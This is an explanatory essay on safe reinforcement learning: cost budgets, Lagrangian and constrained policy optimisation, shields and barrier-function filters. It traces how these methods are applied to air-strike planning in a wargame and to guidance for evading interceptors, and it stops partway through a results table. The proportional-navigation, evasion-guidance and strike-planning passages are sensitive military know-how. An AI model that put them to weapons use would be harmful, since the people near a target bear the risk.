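# Safe Reinforcement Learning and Weapons Guidance: How Safety Methods Reach Military Use

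## Reinforcement learning, missile guidance and the meanings of "safe"

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The software tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score after each one, and adjusts itself to maximize the total. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the controller must respect during training, in use, or both. Engineers want such limits for delivery drones, industrial robots and self-driving cars. Some also want them for missiles, combat aircraft and software that plans air strikes, where the word "safe" should be used more carefully than it usually is.

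### A drone that learns to land

In *Ask to Land*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a drone, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, that is designed to land on whatever a user describes. The user types a phrase such as "black chair", image-recognition software finds the object in the camera picture, and a neural network flies the drone down onto it, even if the platform is moving.

The state is the full situation at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the drone and the platform and which way the drone leans. The drone never has all this information. It works from an observation, which here consists of a small image showing the target in white and everything else in black, the target's position in that image, and the drone's own attitude, speed and rotation. An action is what the controller can set, which for this drone is its total thrust and three rates of turn. The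 policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is the neural network, the part that training changes.

The reward is the number the designers assign to each moment of flight. Sun and colleagues added up four parts: one for being horizontally close to the platform, one for descending more slowly at lower heights, one for keeping the target near the centre of the picture, and a group of small penalties for tilted or jerky flight.

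Training aims to maximize the total reward over a whole flight. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network coverage and is running low on battery. Staying above a crowd of users brings the most reward right now, but leaving to recharge brings the most over the whole mission. The standard formula adds up the rewards but shrinks the later ones: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

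In ordinary RL, the software learns which actions earn rewards by trying both good and bad ones, which is one reason to start in a simulator. Sun and colleagues wrote the drone's physics as equations that a computer can differentiate, so the software could calculate how a small change in the policy would change the total reward instead of estimating it from many flights.

None of the four parts of that reward depends on whether someone is standing next to the platform.

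### Why reward is not enough

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for bad outcomes. Suppose a delivery drone earns 100 points for reaching its pad and loses one point for every second in the air. The straight route crosses a runway and takes 40 seconds, while the route around it takes 60. Without a penalty, the drone scores 60 by crossing and 40 by going around, so it crosses. A 30-point penalty for crossing lowers that score to 30, so the drone goes around. If the wind then changes so that the straight route takes 50 seconds and the detour takes 90, the drone scores 20 by crossing and 10 by going around, so it crosses again. It has not malfunctioned, because it is still choosing the route with the higher score. Crossing now saves 40 seconds, which is worth more than the 30-point penalty.

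A huge penalty has the opposite problem. If the penalty is 10,000 points, a one per cent chance that a gust carries the drone over the line lowers the average score by 100 points, as much as the landing earns. The best-scoring policy is then to stay on the ground and score zero.

Bista similarly argues that a learner facing a penalty of 100 for a collision may still choose to collide if the expected reward elsewhere is higher, or if its estimates of future reward are poor. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With γ at 0.95, a penalty of 100 that is 50 steps ahead counts for less than 8 points now.

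Penalties can also backfire in ways that are hard to foresee. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes an example involving a robot for work on the Moon. One way to impose a limit is to treat each violation as if it raised the chance that the run ends immediately, which scales down the reward. But designers also subtract points for things like power consumption, and the scaling shrinks those deductions too. If a step earns 1 point for the task and loses 3 for power, the net is −2. Halving everything makes the net −1, so breaking the limit has improved the score. The paper avoids this by making every term of the reward zero or more, so that scaling down can never raise the score.

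Penalties still have uses. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that a penalty is often the more natural choice when the aim is to discourage something or trade it off rather than enforce a non-negotiable requirement. On that view, a designer would penalise jerky flight but set a limit for a runway. The paper also accepts that a constraint satisfied on training data may fail on new cases, but adds that penalties generalise no better.

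A learned policy can perform well in training and still be unsafe. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) observe that learned policies for quadrotors (drones with four rotors) offer no guarantee of respecting safety limits, in training or in use. Safe RL tries to provide such guarantees, for instance by giving the learner a cost budget it may not exceed, or by adding a safety filter that checks each action before the vehicle takes it.

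### Guidance, flight control and the choice of target

For the landing drone, a person names the target, the policy steers towards it, and a low-level controller turns the policy's commands into motor speeds. Weapons involve the same three jobs. Target selection is deciding whom or what to attack. Guidance turns measurements of the target into steering commands. Flight control is the inner loop that moves fins or thrusters to carry out those commands.

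The difference between these meanings of "safe" matters a great deal when interpreting a safety result. A flight controller that always keeps a missile within its structural limits will do so whether the target is a tank or an ambulance.

In practice, the boundaries between choosing a target, guidance and flight control shift. The policy that Sun and colleagues trained commands thrust and rates of turn directly, so it handles guidance and some of what a designer might otherwise leave to flight control. The software also makes part of the choice of target. The user types "black chair", but if the camera picks up several candidates, the software chooses among them based on its confidence in each and how close each is to the centre of the picture. This matters little with chairs, but an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. "Selects"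 refers to exactly this step from a described kind of object to one particular object.

Guidance is probably the least familiar of the three jobs, and biologists who study birds of prey explain it well. *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law* treats a guidance law as a mathematical rule that connects sensory input to motor output. *Physics-based simulations of aerial attacks by peregrine falcons* applies such a rule in a loop. The model falcon measures the direction of its prey, with some error, and uses the measurement to estimate how fast that direction is changing. The guidance rule converts the estimate into a commanded turn, which the wings and body carry out as far as physics allows. By then both birds have moved, so the loop repeats with a new direction. A homing missile goes through the same stages, with a sensor in place of the eye and fins in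 place of the wings.

The guidance rule is usually some form of proportional navigation, which most homing missiles built to hit aircraft use. Sailors watch for any ship that keeps the same compass bearing as it draws nearer, because it is on a collision course. Proportional navigation steers the missile onto such a course. Whenever the line of sight to the target rotates, the missile turns in the same direction, at a rate proportional to the rotation, until the line stops rotating.

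The same steering rule can be used to hit a target or to avoid obstacles. *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* reports that pigeons steering towards a gap between obstacles are best modelled by the rule that best models attacking falcons, with the middle of the gap as the "target". The rule's advantage over other single-input rules was statistically significant when one set of parameters had to fit all the flights, but not when each flight had its own. Learned guidance is probably not tied to one purpose either.

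### Safe for whom?

The technical literature defines safety in many ways, though these definitions don't quite address what a safe policy keeps safe. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five. Two are general definitions, about protection from harm and the control of recognised dangers. Under the third, people label some states unsafe and a safe agent never reaches them. The fourth requires agents to act as humans want. The fifth requires that an agent can always return from any state it reaches, so that it can undo its mistakes.

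These definitions give different results for a missile. A missile that has hit its target cannot return to an earlier state, so any working missile is unsafe under the last definition. Under the definition by labels, the result depends on who labels the states. If the labels cover only states in which the missile breaks up in flight, then a missile that never breaks up is safe. Under the definition based on human desires, the result depends on whose desires count, since the people launching the missile and the people in the target area presumably want different things.

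Bista sorts the field differently, into seven notions of safety. One caps the average cost, another caps the probability of a violation, and a third requires the system to always stay within a set of safe states. The other four are safety during training, safety after deployment, robustness to errors in the model, and limits that apply jointly to several agents. These distinctions help describe how strict a limit is and when it applies, but not who benefits.

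Gu and colleagues come closer to a useful distinction by separating the safety of the agent, its environment and humans. For weapons, "humans" is too broad, because the designer owes different things to a pilot and a passer-by. A more useful question is whether a limit protects the vehicle, its own side's crews, bystanders or the mission.

The vehicle is the easiest case. Cesareo and colleagues limit how far a quadrotor may tilt, and a missile's structural limits serve a similar purpose. Protecting the vehicle often helps the mission too, since a missile that stays intact is more likely to reach its target. The tilt limit also sped up the quadrotor's training by keeping the learner in safe regions, without producing worse policies.

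In work on strike planning, safety can mean protecting both the crews and the mission. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained policies to propose air strikes in a commercial wargame. Their limits require crewed aircraft to survive, keep a fuel reserve and stay out of closed airspace. A policy trained without those limits earned the highest reward of all those tested, but it broke at least one limit in 44 per cent of its simulated test missions. The survival limit protects the crews, and the fuel reserve protects both the crews and the mission. The airspace limit might protect airliners, a neutral state or the strike aircraft themselves, but the rule doesn't specify which. None of the three limits refers to people on the ground near the target.

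Some civil research does include limits to protect bystanders. In *SafeSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025) taught small drones to land among stationary obstacles that stood in for a dense crowd. In simulation with stationary landing pads, their method succeeded in 95 per cent of landings, against about 92 per cent for an earlier method, but took 17 seconds rather than 12. With moving pads, success fell to 80 per cent. In the real-world test, four of five indoor flights past three obstacles landed successfully.

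The mathematics is the same for all four kinds of protection. A designer defines a number called a cost, say 1 if the system breaks a limit and 0 if it does not, and requires the learner to keep it low. The algorithm receives only this number, so the calculation is the same whether the 1 stands for a cracked wing, a dead pilot, an injured pedestrian or a failed delivery. Bagci and colleagues score each mission this way, so a lost crew and a thin fuel reserve count equally. A method developed to protect pedestrians can therefore protect a bomber using the same equations.

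Bystanders' safety is harder to measure than a vehicle's condition. A drone has sensors for its own tilt and an aircraft has a fuel gauge, but bystanders must first be detected outdoors, while they move and perhaps take cover. A system that misses them records no safety violation and looks perfectly safe. For this reason alone, a method that keeps a vehicle within its limits offers only weak evidence that it will protect civilians.

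### Two meanings of "dual use"

People often call methods like these dual use, a term with two meanings. According to *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, it now commonly means technology with both civil and military uses. Debates about technology and society often use it more broadly, for anything with a good or harmless intended use and a potentially harmful unintended one.

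Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, compare two meanings of "dual use". For technology with both civilian and military uses, they cite US export regulations. For research that can be used for good or harm, they cite the Fink Report, a 2004 study of risky research in the life sciences. Its definition covers research that could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that threaten public health, the environment or national security. They also point out that the broadest definition, "usable for good or bad", includes kitchen knives, and they suggest demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible test.

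The civil–military sense is the relevant one for export law and for tracing a method from a delivery drone to a missile, and it is the better default when the term is used without qualification. The beneficial–harmful sense belongs mainly to arguments about what researchers should publish, and writers who intend it do well to say so.

Military use of a civil product is often also a use that its maker regards as harmful. Civilian drones increasingly come with software that navigates and tracks people or objects, and Boulanin and colleagues report that armed forces and non-state groups have been quick to exploit it. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but they have been used on a massive scale in many conflicts, especially in Ukraine.

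The harmful and military senses don't always overlap. A faked recording that sways an election does harm without any military involvement. A constraint that reduces the expected number of civilian deaths in a strike plan is military, and its designers would call it beneficial. Whether it also counts as harmful depends on whether commanders who have it order more strikes.

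## Constrained reinforcement learning: limits as cost budgets

Constrained reinforcement learning scores a system with a reward, which measures how well it does its task, and a separate cost, which measures how often or how badly it breaks a limit. The designer sets a budget for the cost, and training searches for the policy with the highest reward that stays within that budget. Most of the test problems involve simulated robots, but researchers have also applied the method to planning air strikes and to vehicles that dodge interceptors.

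### Two scores and a budget

The standard mathematical description of an RL problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the rewards, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost and a budget. The problem is then to choose the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

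J_R is the expected total reward, the average over many runs of the same policy. J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. If a run costs 1 when it breaks a limit and 0 when it doesn't, J_C is the share of runs that break the limit, and d = 0.05 allows up to 5 per cent of runs to break it. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Gu and colleagues list budgets on the total cost of a run, on the average cost per step, and on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold. Other methods limit the cost at every step.

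In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed making constrained RL the standard way to state safety requirements for systems that learn by trial and error. The paper accompanied OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. They argued that a list of things a robot must not do carries over between jobs better than a reward does. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both.

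### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the budget back into a penalty, but lets training set the size of the penalty. It works with the combined score

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It runs the current policy for a while and compares the average cost with the budget. If the cost is over budget, λ goes up, and if it is under, λ goes down, though never below zero. Then the policy improves itself against the reward minus λ times the cost, and the cycle starts again. As a formula, the new λ is the larger of zero and λ + α(J_C − d), where α sets how fast the price moves.

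The delivery drone scores 60 points by crossing a runway and 40 by going around. In this example, the budget allows one crossing in 100 flights (a real airport would presumably allow none), α is 10, and λ starts at zero. In the first round the drone crosses on every flight, so J_C is 1 and λ rises by 10 × (1 − 0.01), or 9.9. It rises to 19.8 after the second round and 29.7 after the third. Crossing is then worth 30.3 points, less than the detour's 40, so the drone goes around. A fixed penalty of 30 failed to prevent crossings in windier conditions, where crossing was worth 40 points more than the detour. A drone training in that wind would keep crossing until λ passed 40.

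The example also shows the method's best-known weakness. Once the drone goes around on every flight, it is under budget, so λ falls by 0.1 a round. Nearly 100 rounds later, λ drops below 20, the drone crosses on every flight for a round, and λ jumps back up. The crossing rate averaged over training settles at the budget of 1 per cent, but each policy along the way crosses on either every flight or none.

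Real learners change their policies gradually, which makes the swings smaller but does not remove them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. It gets worse when a neural network supplies a different multiplier for each state, partly because the network may also penalise safe areas close to a hazard. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) regulates the cost roughly as a thermostat regulates temperature, using a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduced the oscillation in simulation, but the paper leaves use on real robots to future work.

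The multiplier affects the policy only during training. The trained policy does not track its accumulated costs, so in wind unlike any it trained in, nothing in the method stops it from crossing the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A Lagrangian learner may exceed its cost budget for much of its training, because the theory guarantees a policy within budget only once training has converged. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every intermediate policy within budget in *Constrained Policy Optimization*.

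Their method, CPO, uses a batch of runs to estimate how small changes to the policy would alter the reward and the cost. It then makes the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. The new policy must also stay close to the old one, because the estimates are only reliable nearby. If no nearby policy meets the budget, the update reduces the cost without regard to reward. CPO still uses a multiplier internally, but it calculates a new one from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian method adjusts the old one up or down.

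Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far a single update can overshoot:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions shift the expected future cost in the worst-affected state. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows the expected discounted cost to exceed its limit by about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so every policy would satisfy the bound.

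Experimental results are therefore more informative than the theorem, but they conflict. In the 2017 tests, simulated robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone, or earned them for collecting apples but had to avoid bombs. CPO stayed close to its cost limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected. Fixed penalties also did badly. For a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 produced policies with enormous costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

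Ray and colleagues, with Achiam as a co-author, got the opposite ranking on 18 harder tasks. CPO's overrun of the cost budget was 59 per cent of an unconstrained learner's, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for two Lagrangian methods. Staying closer to the budget reduced the Lagrangian methods' reward to 24 and 33 per cent of the unconstrained learner's, while CPO earned 78 per cent. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors. Their version of CPO also left out a component of the 2017 version that predicted failures, which may have made some difference.

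### A limit on average, or in every situation

Both methods limit an average, so individual values can still be far above the limit. Bagci and colleagues, who developed the strike-planning framework CONCORD, illustrate this with an abstract example that applies equally to a delivery drone.

Suppose calm and gusty days are equally common, and the operator will tolerate limit violations on 5 per cent of flights. A risky route earns a reward of 1.0 and violates a limit on 60 per cent of flights on either kind of day. A cautious route earns 0.8 and violates a limit on 10 per cent of flights on gusty days and none on calm days. Deferring the delivery earns 0.3 and violates no limits. The best choice depends on how the operator interprets "5 per cent".

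| Reading of the limit | Calm day | Gusty day | Mean reward | Violation rate on gusty days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | risky | risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| 5% averaged over all days | cautious | cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% on each kind of day | cautious | cautious half the time, otherwise defer | 0.675 | 5% |
| 5% for every plan chosen | cautious | defer | 0.55 | 0% |

The ordinary CMDP uses the second row, where violations average exactly 5 per cent. This meets the limit, but every violation happens on a gusty day, and the rate on those days is twice the limit. Under the strictest reading, the reward falls by almost a third and half the deliveries are cancelled.

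An average limit also means that the learned policy can concentrate risk on some people. If the gusty-day route passes over one neighbourhood, its residents bear all of the violations even though the fleet's average stays within the limit. Interpreting a safety statistic therefore requires knowing what it was averaged over.

Even the strictest limit in the table allows some rate of violations. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that a budget on expected cost can permit rare catastrophes on individual runs. They require the probability of catastrophic failure to be zero, and use a safety filter to override any action that would make failure unavoidable.

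### Why 59 clean trials

The drone operator in the table already knows the violation rates, but a learner has to estimate them. Showing that a rate is low takes more trials than one might expect.

If a route breaks a limit on 5 per cent of flights, the chance of n clean flights in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is no higher than 5 per cent, that chance must be below 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 flights and 0.0485 for 59, so the minimum is 59 clean flights. A single violation raises the requirement to 93 flights.

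The test is hard to pass even for good routes. A route with a true violation rate of 3 per cent, which is within the limit, has only about a one in six chance of completing 59 flights without a violation. Stricter limits require far more flights without a violation, such as 2,995 for a limit of one in a thousand.

If training penalises or blocks a learner whenever it tries something uncertain, the learner may never collect the 59 flights that would show the cautious route is acceptable on calm days. In that case, it defers every day and earns 0.30. Its safety record is perfect, but the record would look the same if no acceptable route existed.

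### Planning air strikes in a wargame

CONCORD tests these ideas in the wargame Command: Modern Operations. A policy receives a mission description and chooses a complete plan in a single decision, from 8,640 combinations, including standing down. The five scenarios use fictional sides. The policy may break the limits on aircrew survival, fuel reserves and closed airspace in at most 5 per cent of missions.

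Bagci and colleagues compared seven learners, each with 8,000 simulated training missions and three separate training runs. The first is PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier, and a variant of it also rules out strike routes known in advance to cross closed airspace. CPO and a simpler relative called FOCOPS limit the average cost, while ASCPO limits an upper estimate of the cost.

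The seventh method, HardNet-PPO, is the paper's own and aims to keep the violation rate within 5 per cent in every scenario. Five neural networks each estimate the chance that a plan will break a limit, based on the missions flown so far. A plan joins the "certified set" only if it passes the airspace check and the highest of the five estimates is 5 per cent or less. The policy can choose only from this set, which always includes standing down, much as a shield blocks unsafe actions in flight. "Certified" overstates the assurance, because the screening relies on learned estimates that can be wrong.

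The table gives results on new variations of the same five scenarios. "Recommended" plans are each policy's first choice. "Sampled" plans are drawn from the policy's whole range of options, as would happen if a planning tool offered alternatives. The last column gives the highest violation rate in any one scenario and training run.

| Learner | Mean reward | Strike held back | Violations, recommended | Violations, sampled | Worst scenario, sampled |
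|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 0.69 | 0% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 99.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.58 | 27% | 0.4% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, closed routes removed | 0.57 | 20% | 6.8% | 7.9% | 74.0% |
| CPO | 0.50 | 55% | 1.7% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| FOCOPS | 0.50 | 47% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 21.5% |
| ASCPO | 0.35 | 95% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 39.0% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.57 | 26% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

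HardNet-PPO was the only learner whose measured violation rate stayed within 5 per cent in every scenario and training run, for both recommended and alternative plans. In 27 of those 30 tests, the data supported a true rate within 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS matched it on recommended plans, so HardNet-PPO's advantage is in the alternative plans and in its behaviour during training. These results come from only three training runs per method in one simulator.

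The problem with averages also appeared. One CPO policy broke a limit in 3.4 per cent of its recommended missions overall, which is within budget, but in one scenario the rate was 17 per cent. The overall figure would understate the risk for a commander about to fly that scenario.

Neither the reward nor the limits account for harm to civilians. A designer could add expected civilian casualties as another cost with its own budget, but it is much less clear that a budget could express the legal limits on force. The paper names no funder.

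### An energy budget for evading interceptors

In *Exoatmospheric Evasion Guidance Law with Total Energy Limit via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to steer a vehicle away from a pursuing interceptor above the atmosphere. The vehicle has no air to push against there, so every manoeuvre uses some of its limited energy. The cost is the energy spent on manoeuvring, and the budget caps the total for the whole engagement. The method is a form of Lagrangian RL with an extra network that predicts future cost.

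With perfect information, the vehicle escaped in all 100 simulated test engagements under each of three energy budgets, and stayed within the budget each time. Two scripted manoeuvres succeeded in 82 and 62 of the same engagements. A vehicle trained with ordinary RL and an energy penalty also escaped every time, so in this test the constraint improved control over energy use but not the chance of escape. Doubling the weight of the energy penalty sometimes did not significantly change the energy used, whereas a budget let the designers choose a figure and get close to it.

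Measurement errors cut the success rate with the tightest budget to between 87 and 16 per cent, depending on the error, while the two looser budgets still gave 100 per cent. Energy use also went slightly over all three budgets at some error levels. Yan and colleagues call their method a "soft constraint" because the learner may prioritise reward and exceed the limit early in training before settling within it. A real vehicle has a fixed energy supply, so if its policy used too much, it would run out before the engagement ended.

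This study is probably the clearest example of safe RL that does not involve safety in the everyday sense. The budget protects the vehicle's energy supply and therefore its mission, which, according to the paper, may be to strike a target. None of the study's limits concern civilians. The authors work at Chinese air force and naval engineering universities, and two civil bodies funded their work, the National Natural Science Foundation of China and its counterpart in Shaanxi province.

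### How cost budgets fail

A constrained learner limits only the costs that someone has specified. Some of the easier Safety Gym tasks include a fragile vase but assign no cost to hitting it, so the robot can knock it over without penalty. The same problem occurred on a larger scale in CONCORD. The reward contained nothing about closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly higher, so unconstrained PPO flew through it in 1,000 of 3,000 test missions. Those entries account for most of its 44 per cent violation rate.

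Critics of constrained RL say that it moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost without solving it. Ray and colleagues accept that badly designed costs can produce unsafe systems. They reply that human judgements can help train a cost function, as they can a reward function, and that separating what a system should do from what it must not do may make the prohibitions easier to learn. This answer is reasonable for a household robot, whose owner can say what it must not break, but weaker for a weapon, because the people who most need the limits have no part in setting them.

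Gu and colleagues warn that a loose cost budget may fail to keep the system safe while it learns, and that a budget of zero may ruin its performance.

Learning about a limit also tends to involve breaking it. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that keep no memory of past experience must repeatedly go through unsafe events to learn from them. In CONCORD, unconstrained PPO broke limits in 2,760 to 4,332 of its 8,000 training missions, depending on the run. HardNet-PPO, which restricts how often it tries risky actions, did so in 317 to 332, and the other constrained learners in 533 to 2,028. Even the lowest figure would be intolerable for a robot learning among factory workers, but a strike planner training in a wargame uses up only computer time, so this drawback probably holds back civil uses more than military ones.

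Rationing violations can also keep a learner from finding safe, effective plans, which is the problem of the 59 clean trials. Two of the CONCORD scenarios each had at least one plan that broke no limits in testing and destroyed most of its targets. Five constrained learners, with three training runs each per scenario, found such plans in three of 30 attempts and held the strike back in 23. In two of HardNet-PPO's runs on one scenario, 55 of 58 and 54 of 64 exploratory missions broke a limit, according to its logs, so it never gathered the evidence it needed to commit. Unconstrained PPO found safe plans in three of its six attempts, but only after a period in which about two thirds of its training missions in the scenario broke a limit.

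A policy can avoid violations without being useful, either by standing down or by launching strikes that achieve nothing. One HardNet-PPO policy launched its strike in all 200 test missions of a scenario, broke no limits and destroyed nothing. Bagci and colleagues therefore want violation rates reported alongside how often the system stood down and what its missions achieved. They treat needless standing down as a fault to fix through better exploration. Fixing it would mean more strikes, though people living near the target are safest when none is launched.

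## Shields and barrier functions: correcting actions during flight

A cost budget shapes a policy only during training, whereas a safety filter checks the policy's actions while the vehicle is moving. When the policy proposes an action, a monitor checks whether it would break a limit now or make a later violation unavoidable. If so, the filter replaces it with a safe action.

One filter of this kind, Auto GCAS, already protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less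 than 3,000 feet to spare.

Engineers call this run-time assurance. They pair a controller they can't fully trust with a monitor and a trusted backup. The untrusted controller can be an unconscious pilot or a neural network, because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works. That makes the approach attractive for learned controllers. Civil aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and testing could hardly establish that rate for a neural network. With run-time assurance, engineers verify the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler, and don't have to repeat that work each time they retrain the policy. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

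Some filters switch to a backup controller when danger is close, as Auto GCAS does. Others keep using the policy but change its action as little as possible.

### Shields: working backwards from the wall

A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. A filter therefore needs a description of the states from which safety can still be maintained.

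A warehouse cart that is moving at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If a wall is 18 m ahead, one more second of coasting would leave only 8 m, so a shield blocks coasting and the cart has to brake. If the wall is 25 m ahead, coasting would leave 15 m, and the shield may allow it.

A computer can reach the same answer without the formula by working backwards from the collisions. To keep the list of states short, this example limits the cart to speeds of 0, 5 or 10 m/s and to one action each second, either coasting or braking. One second of braking takes it from 10 m/s to 5 m/s over 7.5 m, or from 5 m/s to a stop over 2.5 m.

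The first pass deletes every state in which the cart hits the wall within a second whichever action it takes. These are the states at 10 m/s with less than 7.5 m left and at 5 m/s with less than 2.5 m left. The second pass deletes every state in which both actions lead either into the wall or into a state already deleted. It removes the states at 10 m/s with between 7.5 and 10 m left, because braking avoids the wall for one second but leaves the cart at 5 m/s with less than 2.5 m to go. A third pass finds nothing more to delete, so the calculation stops. The cart can stop in time from any state that remains, and the shield allows only actions that lead to one of these states. It therefore blocks coasting at 10 m/s with 18 m left, because a second later the cart would be at 10 m/s with 8 m left, a state the second pass deleted.

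*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea to RL. It treats the calculation as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that a rough model of the world permits. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since closing it at 3 could run the tank dry. Between these levels, the learner is free to search for the settings that save the most energy.

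A shield can restrict the learner to a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace unsafe actions after it chooses. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can either penalise the unsafe proposal or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions in both cases, so the shield has to stay on after training.

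They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, under the rough model, it could lead to a violation. A vague model allows more outcomes, so the shield can still block many actions. If the water tank model specified only that inflow was under 10 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the tank held about 70 litres.

Newer tools automate much of the work. With the software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single command turns a small grid world into the mathematical model, and the software computes the shield once, before training starts. In one test world, an agent must avoid capture by an adversary. The shield assumes that the adversary plays as well as possible, so the agent can learn its task without having to learn by trial and error how to escape.

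Listing every state works for grids and water tanks but soon becomes impossible for vehicles, because six variables with 100 values each give a trillion states.

### Barrier functions: the smallest correction

A barrier function replaces the list with a formula. Its value, h, is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

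For example, suppose a controller directly sets the speed u of a robot on a rail, so that x′ = u, and the robot must not pass x = 10 m. Then h = 10 − x and dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(10 − x). At x = 8 m with α = 0.5 s⁻¹, u may be at most 1 m/s.

The filter chooses the permitted speed closest to the policy's output by minimizing (u − u_policy)² subject to u ≤ α(10 − x). An output of 0.7 m/s goes through unchanged, while 3 m/s is reduced to 1 m/s. If the policy keeps outputting 3 m/s, the remaining distance to the limit shrinks from 2 m to 0.74 m after two seconds and to 0.27 m after four, but never reaches zero.

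The cart is harder because its brakes directly change its speed, not its position. If h were simply the distance to the wall, braking could not immediately change dh/dt. It is better to define h as the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, or d − v²/10. This h is zero exactly at the edge of the set that the shield calculated. With α = 0.5, the filter requires braking of at least 3 m/s² when the wall is 18 m away. At 25 m, where the shield allowed another second of coasting, the filter requires at least 1.25 m/s². The filter therefore intervenes earlier and more gently than the shield, though a larger α would make it start braking later.

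Finding a good h for a real vehicle is usually the hard part. Still, the method isn't limited to carts. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet modified for research.

### What a filter does to training

If the filter is on during training, the learner never breaks a limit while it experiments, but it may never learn to manage without the filter. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) set out to measure these effects in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes or changes one component of a system at a time to see what each contributes.

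They trained 880 policies, ten in each of 88 set-ups, and the ten differed only in their random starting point. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a small spacecraft, in two dimensions and in three, under a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft approached. They used two RL algorithms, PPO and SAC, the second of which puts more weight on trying new actions, and four types of filter. Two filters switched to a backup controller, and two made the smallest correction. In each pair, one filter used a safe set worked out in advance, and the other simulated the backup controller to check whether it could still keep the system safe.

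The experiment compared five ways of training. Two used no filter, one with a penalty for breaking a limit and one without. The other three used a filter. One of these used the filter alone, one added a penalty each time the filter intervened, and one recorded the corrected action as if the learner had chosen it. Each finished policy then flew 100 tests with the filter on and 100 with it off.

The table gives the results for PPO with a switching filter that simulates its backup.

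| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
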